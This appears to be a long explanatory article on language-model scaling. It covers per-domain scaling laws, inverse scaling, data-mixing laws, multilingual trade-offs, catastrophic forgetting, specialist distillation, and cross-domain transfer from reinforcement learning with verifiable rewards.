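| Following instructions | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Common sense | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Logic and language puzzles | 0.66 | 0.45 |

Model size and the amount of training text both have positive effects on all four skills, so increasing both should improve them all. But the best way to split a fixed amount of compute between them depends on the skill. At about 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated optimum is 0.7 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens for mathematics, but 71 billion parameters and 0.15 trillion tokens for common sense.

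These optima are too extreme to follow in practice. Size and text contribute almost independently in the fitted formula, so the optimum usually puts as much as possible into whichever has the larger effect, often up to the limit that the researchers set. The direction of the difference is more credible. Developers also choose which subjects the text covers, which can create further trade-offs within a fixed budget.

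### How far can the small models be trusted?

The largest training budget in the relative scaling experiments was 10²⁰ FLOP. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* gives the budget of Meta's Llama 3 as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 380,000 times as large.

Extended that far, the Nemotron-CC result, with Δβ at −0.048, implausibly predicts that the humanities loss would fall below the STEM loss at about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP and be roughly 45% lower at Llama 3's budget. More likely, the ratio of the two losses levels off as each approaches its own floor. The experiments are good evidence that humanities catches up with STEM among small models, but they can't show how the two losses compare at much larger budgets.

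Overall loss can sometimes be predicted well beyond the fitted range. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, cite a scaling law that predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model with an error of 0.2%, although that model used 300 times as much compute as the largest one in the fit. Llama 3, however, used more than a thousand times as much compute again. Marin Community's *About Delphi* also notes that the models from that project were trained mainly on English web text and received no post-training. An accurate prediction of their average loss doesn't show that losses in individual domains are equally predictable.

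The choice of formula also affects extrapolation, because small differences between curves fitted to the same experiments can grow considerably outside the range of those experiments. *Predictable Scale (Part II)* proposes a replacement for the Chinchilla law and reports that the older law's extrapolation error is 433% higher than the replacement's.

### Tasks that barely respond to scale

Predicting what people will think or do is a useful test because developers rarely train models for it. Ziems and colleagues tested the 85 DCLM models from the relative scaling experiments on three such tasks: predicting answers to an international values survey, choices in psychology experiments, and people's later answers in a long-running American study. Loss fell as compute increased in all three. Compute explained 85% of the variation in loss for the values survey, 88% for the American study and 97%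 for the psychology experiments.

Some results differed widely from the averages. The researchers also tested 35 larger models and compared their scores on general benchmarks with how closely they matched real survey answers. The benchmark scores explained 60% of the variation in that match for Canada but only about 6% for Pakistan. They explained more for places whose cities appeared more often in a sample of the training text, which fits the finding about regional Englishes.

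Scale barely helped models predict people's behavior in a few psychology experiments. In one, people repeatedly chose between options whose rewards were related, so learning about one option gave clues about others. More compute didn't help the models predict these choices. To check whether the models just needed examples, Ziems and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on the experiments. In four of the five experiments with the weakest scaling, the largest models still had no statistically significant advantage over the smallest. This is the best evidence here that scale doesn't help everywhere, although the models were small by current standards.

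The best model correctly predicted 65% of answers in the American study. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another 5 percentage points would take more than 1,000 times as much compute, and that accuracy would never exceed 77%. The compute estimate is a reason to doubt that scale alone will solve the task, but the 77% limit is less convincing. It is roughly the accuracy that their straight line relating loss to accuracy gives at zero loss. A model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 1 and would therefore always be right, so the line must become inaccurate before loss reaches zero.

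### When larger models did worse

On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, a pattern called *inverse scaling*. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest begun in 2022 to find such tasks, awarded prizes to eleven. One was to finish a famous saying with an unexpected last word. Larger models had memorized the saying better, so they were more likely to ignore the instruction and write the usual ending.

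Many of these declines reversed at larger scale. In 2023 Jason Wei and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, the largest trained with five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance still got worse with scale on only four of the eleven tasks. On six it fell and then recovered, and on one it improved throughout. Performance may have recovered because medium-sized models are misled by cues that small models miss, while larger models can work out what the task requires.

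In one clear reversal, OpenAI's earlier models did worse on the Hindsight Neglect task as they got larger, but GPT-4 answered every question correctly. The task asks whether a bet was worth taking, given the odds. In the worked examples, good bets happen to win and bad ones happen to lose, so a model may learn to judge by the result. The final question then describes a good bet that lost or a bad one that won.

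These tasks are old and people chose them because models failed at them, so they are weak evidence of how common inverse scaling is. But they do show that one increase in scale can make a model worse at something even if a later increase makes it better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) treats this variety of patterns as a major obstacle to predicting performance on individual tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best scores attainable with a given amount of pretraining compute, but it uses a curve that can only rise or level off, so it cannot show a decline.

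### How smooth loss can give sudden or flat accuracy

Even when loss falls steadily, accuracy may hardly change for a long time and then rise quickly. One cause is binary scoring, which gives no credit for a partly correct answer. If a model gives each correct token the same probability and its loss per token is L, its chance of producing a correct k-token answer is e^(−kL). In the table below, the loss halves with each row.

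| Loss per token | Chance of a correct one-token answer | Chance of a correct 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

Someone who tested only the longer answers might think the ability appeared suddenly, although the model had been improving all along. The score for one-token answers rises more and more slowly because it is close to 100%.

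Multiple-choice tests can hide progress in another way. They usually take the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer. If the correct option rises from 15% to 30% while a wrong one falls from 45% to 40%, the loss on that question falls from 1.90 to 1.20, but the answer is still wrong. A little more progress would raise the score on that question from zero to one. Over many questions of varying difficulty, these jumps tend to average out into an S-shaped curve.

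The wording and scoring of the test also matter. Held and colleagues found that compute explained 28% of the variation in loss when they scored only the letter of each MMLU option, and 61% when they scored the letter together with the option's full text. The highest accuracy was almost the same under both methods, at 82.0% and 81.3%. Much of the apparently erratic scaling therefore came from how it was measured.

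Held and colleagues predict loss from compute, then use an S-shaped curve to convert loss into accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, argue for predicting accuracy directly from compute because errors in the two steps can compound. They found that a simple power law for the logarithm of accuracy gave better predictions on several popular benchmarks, as long as the number of training tokens per parameter stayed fixed. Both approaches can work for tasks that scale smoothly, but there is no guarantee that a given task will.

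### A claimed ceiling on knowledge

*Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models* (Marín, 2025) reports that some abilities stop improving even though loss continues to fall. Marín tested two older families of models, OPT and Pythia, on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. As the OPT models grew from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, their loss fell by 31%, but their accuracy stayed between 19% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 2.4% to 31%. Marín interprets the flat MMLU accuracy as a ceiling on knowledge-heavy tasks and suggests that the models had learned to give wrong answers confidently.

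The evidence doesn't support a general ceiling. College mathematics and abstract algebra are odd choices for a test of knowledge, since they also require reasoning. The experiments date from January 2024 and used models that were already old. The paper's results are also hard to reconcile, because two of the same OPT models score 50% and 44% on MMLU in a later experiment, before any intervention. Those scores match 8 and 7 correct answers out of 16, so the sample may have been tiny.

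The larger models may mostly have learned that the answer should be one of four letters, without learning which letter was right. That is a simpler explanation for the falling loss than confident mistakes. The loss fell from 3.1 to 2.1, still above the 1.39 that a model would get by giving each of the four options a probability of 25%.

Later models have far exceeded the supposed ceiling, including the open models that reached 82% on all of MMLU in the prompt experiments. Marín cautions that his result may not apply beyond the two model families he tested. His experiment also increased only model size, because every OPT model had trained on about the same amount of text. If mathematical skill depends more on the amount of text than on model size, as Cai and colleagues found, increasing size alone is the kind of scaling that would help mathematics least.

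## With a fixed training budget, does a gain in one domain cost another?

If a developer is already using a fixed training budget as well as possible, improving performance in one domain means giving up some in another. The loss is often small because training in one domain can help others. Many developers can also avoid it for a while, since few divide their budgets in the best possible way.

Domains compete for space in the training data, where a token of mathematics takes the place of a token of something else, and for the model's parameters, which all the domains share.

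### A frontier between two domains

Suppose a developer can afford 100 billion training tokens and divides them between mathematics and law. In each domain, the loss above the floor follows a power law with an exponent of 0.3. Call this extra loss 1 for a model that spends the whole budget on that one domain. If a domain gets a share h of the tokens, and each token from the other domain is worth τ of its own, its extra loss is

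(h + τ(1 − h))^(−0.3).

A positive τ means transfer and a negative τ means interference. The table gives the extra loss in mathematics, then in law.

| Tokens for mathematics / law | No effect (τ = 0) | Transfer (τ = 0.3) | Interference (τ = −0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 70% | 1.44 / 1.11 | 1.22 / 1.07 | 1.73 / 1.14 |
| 50% / 50% | 1.23 / 1.23 | 1.14 / 1.14 | 1.32 / 1.32 |
| 70% / 30% | 1.11 / 1.44 | 1.07 / 1.22 | 1.14 / 1.73 |

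Each column shows a *frontier*, a set of results where changing the split of the budget can't lower one loss without raising the other. If training in one domain doesn't affect the other, moving from an equal split to 70% mathematics lowers the mathematics loss by about 0.1 and raises the law loss by about 0.2. Because of diminishing returns, each further equal reduction in the mathematics loss raises the law loss by more.

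Transfer moves the frontier outward, and interference moves it inward. With transfer, an equal split gives 1.14 in both domains instead of 1.23. Doubling the budget multiplies every number in the table by about 0.81, so an equal split without transfer gives 1.00 in both domains, the same as if each had received the whole original budget.

A developer whose model is not yet on the frontier can improve both domains within the same training budget, perhaps by removing garbled pages or choosing a better split. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) prove a more general version of the trade-off under strong assumptions. They too find that shared structure between capabilities can offset it.

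### Predicting the best mixture

Real training data has many domains, and nobody knows in advance how much each one helps the others. A *data-mixing law* is a formula that predicts the loss in one domain from the shares of all the domains in the training data. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, added these shares to the Chinchilla law. With s parameters and t tokens, their simpler formula is

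L = E + 1/(C₁h₁^γ₁ + … + C_k h_k^γ_k) + A/s^a + B/t^b,

where h₁ to h_k are the shares of the k domains. Each C expresses how much text from a domain helps with the domain being predicted, and each γ expresses how quickly its returns diminish. Every predicted domain has its own set of values.

In an invented example with two domains, C is 10 for a domain's own text and 2 for the other's, and both γs are 0.5. Raising the domain's own share from 10% to 50% lowers the mixture term from 0.20 to 0.12. Raising it from 50% to 90% lowers the term only to 0.10.

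This formula gives the same best mixture for models of every size. In a second version, A and B also depend on the mixture, so the best mixture can change as the model or the amount of text grows.

The researchers used a public text collection with seven domains: books, scientific papers, Wikipedia, computer code, Stack Exchange questions and answers, and two sets of web pages. They trained models of 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters on 20 to 60 mixtures per size and fitted both formulas to the results. Then they predicted the losses of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on new mixtures. The simpler formula's error averaged 1.4% and ranged from 0.3% for one set of web pages to 4.5% for Wikipedia. The other formula was slightly more accurate on average but less accurate in five of the seven domains.

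They also trained four models with 7 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens each, so all four used the same compute. For one, they chose the mixture with the lowest predicted average loss over the seven domains. For another, they chose the mixture with the lowest predicted loss on OpenHermes, a small, high-quality dataset from outside the seven. The third model trained on equal shares, and the fourth on the collection's default shares, which are proportional to the amount of text in each domain. Each of the two calculated mixtures had the lowest loss on its own target. The four models' accuracies on some standard tests were:

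| Mixture | MMLU (exam questions) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | HellaSwag (common sense) | ARC-Challenge (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for OpenHermes | 37% | 67% | 72% | 40% |
| Best on average | 32% | 60% | 72% | 40% |
| Equal shares | 30% | 46% | 70% | 40% |
| Default shares | 25% | 51% | 71% | 43% |

The OpenHermes mixture scored 12 points higher on MMLU and 16 points higher on BoolQ than the default mixture, with the same training budget. A standard mixture can therefore leave much room to improve some domains without losses in others. The new mixture scored 3 points lower on ARC-Challenge, but this may be due to chance, since the test has only about 1,200 questions and the researchers trained one model per mixture. Some of the MMLU gain may also come from learning the answer format, since the default model scored no better than guessing.

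Training the small test models to find the mixture took about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in total, four times as much as training one of the 7-billion-parameter models. Shukor and colleagues later found that 10 to 20 mixtures are enough for a good fit, but the method is still worthwhile mainly when the final model is much larger than the test models. It also assumes that no domain runs out of text.

A developer who wants improvement in every domain, not just the lowest average loss, could use the same formulas to look for a mixture that doesn't raise the loss in any domain. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that mixtures chosen with a newer formula gave lower losses than those chosen with the simpler one in four sets of experiments.

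### The price of another language

The trade-off is cleanest to measure between languages, because they are easy to tell apart and researchers can measure the same kind of loss in each. In 2019 Alexis Conneau and colleagues found that adding languages to a model of fixed size at first helped languages with little text, but eventually lowered overall performance because more languages were sharing the same parameters. They called this the *curse of multilinguality*.

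In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured this with 774 training runs, using models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and text in more than 400 languages. To find out which languages help each other, they trained models on two languages in equal parts. They counted the tokens a bilingual model needed to reach the loss that a single-language model reached after 42 billion. If the second language has no effect, the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens, 84 billion, and the pair scores 0. The pair scores 0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens, and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion.

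The average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so interference outweighed transfer in a typical pair. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Help was often one-sided, and across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost uncorrelated with how much B helped A. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

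To work out what it costs to add many languages, they fitted the formula

L = E + A × K^φ/s^a + B × K^ψ/t^b,

where K is the number of languages and t is now the number of tokens per language. They estimated φ at 0.11 and ψ at −0.04. The positive φ means that additional languages strain the model's capacity. The negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less text of its own, because it learns something from the others. The pair scores look less favourable than this, probably because those models had a fixed size and any shortage of capacity counted against them.

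The formula shows how to add languages using the least compute without raising the average loss. The figures for doubling the number of languages come from a Google article by Longpre and Ebrahimi (2026), also titled *ATLAS*.

| Number of languages | Model size | Total text | Text per language | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2 | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | × 0.83 | × 1.96 |
| × 4 | × 1.4 | × 2.74 | × 0.69 | × 3.8 |

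Training two separate models, each for half of the languages, would take twice the original compute. One combined model therefore saves only about 2% of the training compute, although it needs much less storage.

If the developer instead doubles the number of languages without increasing the model's size or the total text, these coefficients imply that the loss above the floor rises by only about 8% in an average language. The rise seems to be larger for English than for most languages, because English gains less from other languages than they gain from it.

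The estimate assumes equal amounts of text in every language and ignores repeated text, but a developer soon runs out of new text in a language like Swahili. Languages also have more in common than many other domains. A fact about chemistry is the same in French and Hindi, while contract law and robot control may share very little, so the trade-off between them could be larger.

### Forgetting what earlier training taught

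Later training can damage abilities a model learned earlier, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Training a model on chemistry changes weights it also uses for history or grammar, and the chemistry examples alone don't prevent those changes from making it worse at these subjects. A model can forget even if it has plenty of spare capacity, so a larger budget may not be enough to prevent forgetting.

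How much a model forgets depends on the training method. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards for its own attempts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and on a model controlling a simulated robot, trained to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

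When both methods reached the same level of success on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning damaged them. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in the old abilities.

The researchers' explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's behaviour less. They measured the change by *KL divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities. One version of it is

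KL = Σ q ln(q/p),

where p is the old model's probability for an answer, q is the new model's, and the sum runs over all the answers.

Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and answers B and C 20% each, and that A and B are both correct. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B whenever the model produces them. If it removes C and keeps A and B in the same proportion, they end up at 75% and 25%, and the KL divergence from the original model is 0.22. If a supervised dataset always gives B, the model learns to do the same, and the divergence is 1.61. Both models are now always right, but the second differs much more from the original.

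To test this explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to recognize both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further only to tell even digits from odd ones, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting across training methods, while the size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. When they chose the supervised answers to minimize the divergence, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore depends on how far training shifts the model's outputs, and reinforcement learning tends to shift them less.

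In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. That is still a strong relationship, but the models were small, and the researchers say nobody knows whether it holds for the largest ones. They also can't explain why changing a model's answers about one subject should harm its answers about another. Reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model sometimes produces, so a model that never solves a certain kind of problem may need supervised examples first, and training on those caused more forgetting.

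### When a new version scores lower

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares the pretrained version of the company's V4-Pro model with that of its predecessor, V3.2, on 24 benchmarks. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V3.2 has 671 billion. V4-Pro scored higher on 21 benchmarks and about the same on one. It scored lower than V3.2 on BigCodeBench, a programming test (59.2% against 63.9%), and on CMath, a set of Chinese school mathematics problems (90.9% against 92.6%).

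Whether this counts as improvement in every domain depends on how finely we divide the domains. DeepSeek sorts the 24 benchmarks into four groups (world knowledge, language and reasoning, code and mathematics, and long documents), and V4-Pro's average score rose in all four. It also gained 14 points on HumanEval, another programming test. But a company that needs the particular skills BigCodeBench tests could still find the new model worse.

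The company also released V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, less than half as many as V3.2. Its pretrained version scored higher than V3.2's on 17 of the 24 benchmarks and lower on six, including BigCodeBench, where it scored 7 points lower. Better data and methods apparently more than made up for the model's smaller size on most of the benchmarks.

These comparisons can't show why particular scores fell, because DeepSeek changed the models' data, design and size at the same time. The models were also tested before post-training, which might have recovered the losses.

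### What the remedies cost

*Replay* mixes some of the old training data into the new. In 2025 Louis Bethune and colleagues reported that using pretraining data for as little as 1% of the fine-tuning mixture could prevent a model from forgetting it. This takes very little compute, but someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it usually doesn't have the original data.

Developers can also train on several domains at once instead of one after another. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek combined reasoning, agentic tasks and human preferences in a single stage of reinforcement learning so that later training wouldn't erase earlier gains.

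A *mixture-of-experts* model uses only some of its parameters at a time. Many of its layers contain a large number of small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, or about 3%. This design adds capacity, which additional languages strain, with less computation than using every parameter would require. Despite the name, the experts aren't specialists in subjects such as law or medicine. The router chooses them separately for each token, except in the first few layers of the V4 models, where a fixed formula assigns them by the token's identification number.

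The extra parameters still take up memory. Even at 4 bits each, 1.6 trillion parameters need 800 gigabytes. Mixture-of-experts models can also be unstable in training. DeepSeek's engineers saw sudden jumps in the loss and traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the routing seemed to make worse. One of their fixes slowed training by about 20% while active, so they used it only after a jump.

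*Merging* combines models by averaging their weights. It needs almost no computation, but averaging two good networks can produce a bad one. Suppose two tiny networks each multiply a number by two weights in turn. One has the weights 1 and 6 and the other has 6 and 1, so both multiply their input by 6. The averaged network has two weights of 3.5 and multiplies its input by 12.25. Merging works better when the models started from the same pretrained network and haven't moved far apart, but staying close limits how much each one can specialize.

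*Specialist distillation* trains a separate model for each domain, then trains one general model to imitate them. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialists in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning, general agentic tasks, agentic programming and agentic search, all from the same pretrained model. The specialists produced training examples for the general model. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the general model was only slightly worse than the specialists, and further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap.

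Separate training also lets developers choose a different setting for each domain. Many developers penalize a model during reinforcement learning for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, which should reduce forgetting. DeepSeek found that different domains needed penalties of different strengths, and that mathematics could improve more with a weak penalty or none.

For the V4 models, the company used more than ten specialists and a different way of combining them. The general model writes its own answers, and the specialists supply the probabilities that they would have given to each possible next token. Training then minimizes

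w₁ × KL(general, specialist 1) + w₂ × KL(general, specialist 2) + …,

where each w is the importance that the developer gives to a specialist. The general model learns from its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, so the findings of Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that it should forget less than it would if it copied finished answers. The trade-off hasn't disappeared, however. If two specialists would answer the same request differently, the weights decide which one the general model follows more closely.

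*DeepSeek-V4* says that this method largely avoids the loss of performance often seen with merging and with mixed reinforcement learning. Only a few months earlier, the V3.2 report had recommended mixed reinforcement learning for balancing domains. Both reports come from the developer, so the change is a reason to be cautious about either claim. Other developers also find the general approach useful. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) notes that Qwen3.5-Omni combines domain specialists into one general model.

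Specialist distillation takes more compute and storage because the developer has to train and store many large models to release one. It also helps most in the domains the developer chose to train specialists for. A domain without a specialist, such as nursing, improves only through transfer from other domains.

### Does a router over specialists count as one system?

A developer could also skip distillation, keep the specialists, and use a router to send each request to one of them. Unlike the router inside a mixture-of-experts model, this one chooses between complete models. If people use the result through a single interface, it is reasonable to call it one system and ask whether it beats its predecessor in every domain, since the definition of across-the-board improvement doesn't depend on the number of networks.

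A fair comparison with a general model must also include the router's mistakes. Suppose a general model succeeds at 70% of tasks, the right specialist at 80%, and the wrong specialist at 40%. A router that chooses correctly 95% of the time gives a success rate of 78%. Routing does better than the general model only if the router chooses correctly more than 75% of the time.

Some tasks don't fit any single specialist. A lawsuit over copied software requires both legal and programming knowledge, and a system that can consult only one specialist may miss how the two affect each other. Benchmarks that test one subject at a time would not reveal this weakness, so a fair comparison has to include tasks that combine subjects.

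A router doesn't enlarge the training budget either. In the two-domain example, separate models trained on 50 billion tokens each would have an extra loss of 1.23, the same as a single model with no transfer between domains. The single model does better than the separate ones if the domains help each other, with an extra loss of 1.14, and worse if they interfere, with an extra loss of 1.32.

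## Does reinforcement learning in checkable subjects improve the others?

Reinforcement learning on mathematics often makes a model better at programming and science too, but it helps less in many other subjects and sometimes makes the model worse at them. Developers can't apply the method directly to most kinds of work, because no program can check whether the work is good. A model improves at that work only if the training transfers to it or if developers find a substitute for the automatic check.

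### How the training loop works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats the same few steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, often 16.
2. A program checks the final answer of each attempt.
3. Each correct attempt earns a reward of 1, and each wrong one earns 0.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that attempts with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
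5. The updated model attempts the next problems.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at a problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. These differences determine how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each attempt. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts.

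The method needs checks that are fast, use little compute and are hard to dispute. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guru, a set of 92,000 checkable problems. For mathematics, a program compares the model's answer with the known one, allowing for differences in notation. For programming, a computer runs the model's code and gives a reward only if the code passes every test. Science answers vary more in wording, so a small language model judges whether they mean the same as the reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds formal proofs, games, and factual questions with answers in a database to the list of checkable domains.

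An essay has no reference answer, and good readers disagree about its quality. The results of a management decision may take months to appear and depend on competitors, customers and luck, and nobody can rerun the year with the opposite decision. A laboratory experiment gives a fairly definite result, but only after days or weeks of physical work. Even programming checks are imperfect, since code can pass a weak set of tests without solving the problem.

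### Training on mathematics alone

The simplest test of transfer is to train a model only on mathematics and test it on other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). After reinforcement learning, the model scored higher on all 12 of their benchmarks, eight of which weren't mathematical. A copy trained instead on worked solutions got worse at all four tests that needed little reasoning, an example of the forgetting described earlier. The researchers also compared more than 20 existing models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made matching gains in other domains. The models trained with reinforcement learning transferred their gains more consistently.

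Huan and colleagues measured transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. The result for non-mathematical reasoning tasks was about 80%, but it would be about 15% without one planning test, ACPBench, on which the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%.

The planning gain itself is doubtful. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 54.3% on ACPBench for the same untrained model, so the low starting score in the earlier study may reflect the prompt or the answer format more than poor planning.

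They also trained that model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from the earlier study's dataset. The table shows the change in percentage points after mathematical training in both studies.

| Benchmark | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng, Huang and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | +27.4 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
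| GPQA Diamond (science) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | +18.2 | +41.8 | +26.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

In the later study, Qwen improved on 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on only 4. Gemma had already gone through post-training, so it probably had less to gain from learning how to lay out an answer. The two Qwen experiments used the same base model and similar problems, yet instruction following improved slightly in one and got worse in the other. The results evidently also depend on how researchers run the training and the tests, so the table doesn't show that training on mathematics improves everything. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training raised its score on the programming test CodeContests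 from 23.6% to 30.2%, but its instruction following fell by another three points.

### Which domains help which

The Guru study compared six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and simulation, in which the model predicts what code will do without running it. Cheng, Hao and colleagues took 3,000 problems from each domain and trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on each set. They repeated the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model.

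The model improved at mathematics, programming and science even when it was trained in another domain. It improved much less at logic, simulation and tables unless it was trained on them directly. The researchers suggest that pretraining had covered the first three subjects thoroughly, so almost any reasoning practice could bring out what the model already knew. But they didn't measure what was in the pretraining data. Difficulty could also explain part of the pattern, because within mathematics and programming, training in other domains raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones.

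Another copy trained on all 18,000 problems did about as well in each domain as the copy that had specialized in it, and sometimes better. This is encouraging for improving every domain at once, but the mixed copy trained on six times as many problems as each specialist. The experiment doesn't show that a developer could get the same result by dividing a fixed number of problems among the domains.

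A model trained on the full Guru dataset solved 39% of a set of logic-grid puzzles. Open-Reasoner-Zero, which started from the same base model but trained mainly on mathematics, solved 1%. Open-Reasoner-Zero was slightly better at mathematics, scoring 81% on MATH500 compared with 77% for the Guru model.

Harder training problems can also narrow the gains. In another of the study's experiments, a model trained on difficult mathematics problems scored 5.9 points higher on AIME 2024, a hard competition, than one trained on problems of mixed difficulty, but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, an easy programming test.

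*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar division. Training in any of four domains improved mathematics, while logic and puzzles improved mainly through training on their own problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares statistical bounds on performance instead of raw scores, and finds improvement in nine of twelve pairs of domains. Mathematics was the most helpful domain to train on, but also the hardest to improve by training on other domains, and database queries were the worst preparation for it. The studies agree that transfer is uneven and often runs in one direction, but they differ on which domains benefit.

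Developers might make use of this unevenness. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing each step's training domain partly by how much it is likely to help the others. The order of domains also matters. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) finds that training in one domain can reduce how much a model later learns in another, and that the reduction was larger when mathematics came before general conversation.

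### From mathematics to conversation

Conversation is a harder test of transfer because a good reply has no single correct form. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the training problems from that of the reward. They trained some copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and others on open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from an exact check or from a *reward model*, a second network trained on human preferences to score whole answers. Each copy in the table had 5,000 training prompts.

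| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Arena-Hard (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8% | 81.1% | 34.3% | 65.8% |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% | 79.4% |
| Half of each, each with its own reward | 81.0% | 81.7% | 46.5% | 76.3% |

Training on mathematics improved conversation a great deal, but training on chat improved it much more. Adding more checkable problems doesn't seem to close the gap, since an earlier model trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

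Surprisingly, chat training improved mathematical performance almost as much as mathematical training did, although nobody checked the answers. The gain therefore can't be mainly new mathematical knowledge. Better formatting doesn't explain it either, because most of the improvement on MATH500 came from fewer reasoning errors. The gain seems to come from a general habit of working through questions carefully, which many kinds of practice can strengthen.

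The chat results warrant more caution because another AI model judged those tests and may share some of the reward model's biases. But the chat-trained model still led on Arena-Hard, 77.0% to 62.8%, after a correction for length and formatting.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, then the base model (the model before this training) sets a limit in every domain. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is the case in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

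Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises the success rate on A to 90% and lowers the rate on B to zero, so the average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found that in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that the training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce. Learning from a stronger model's answers did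 add new ways of reasoning.

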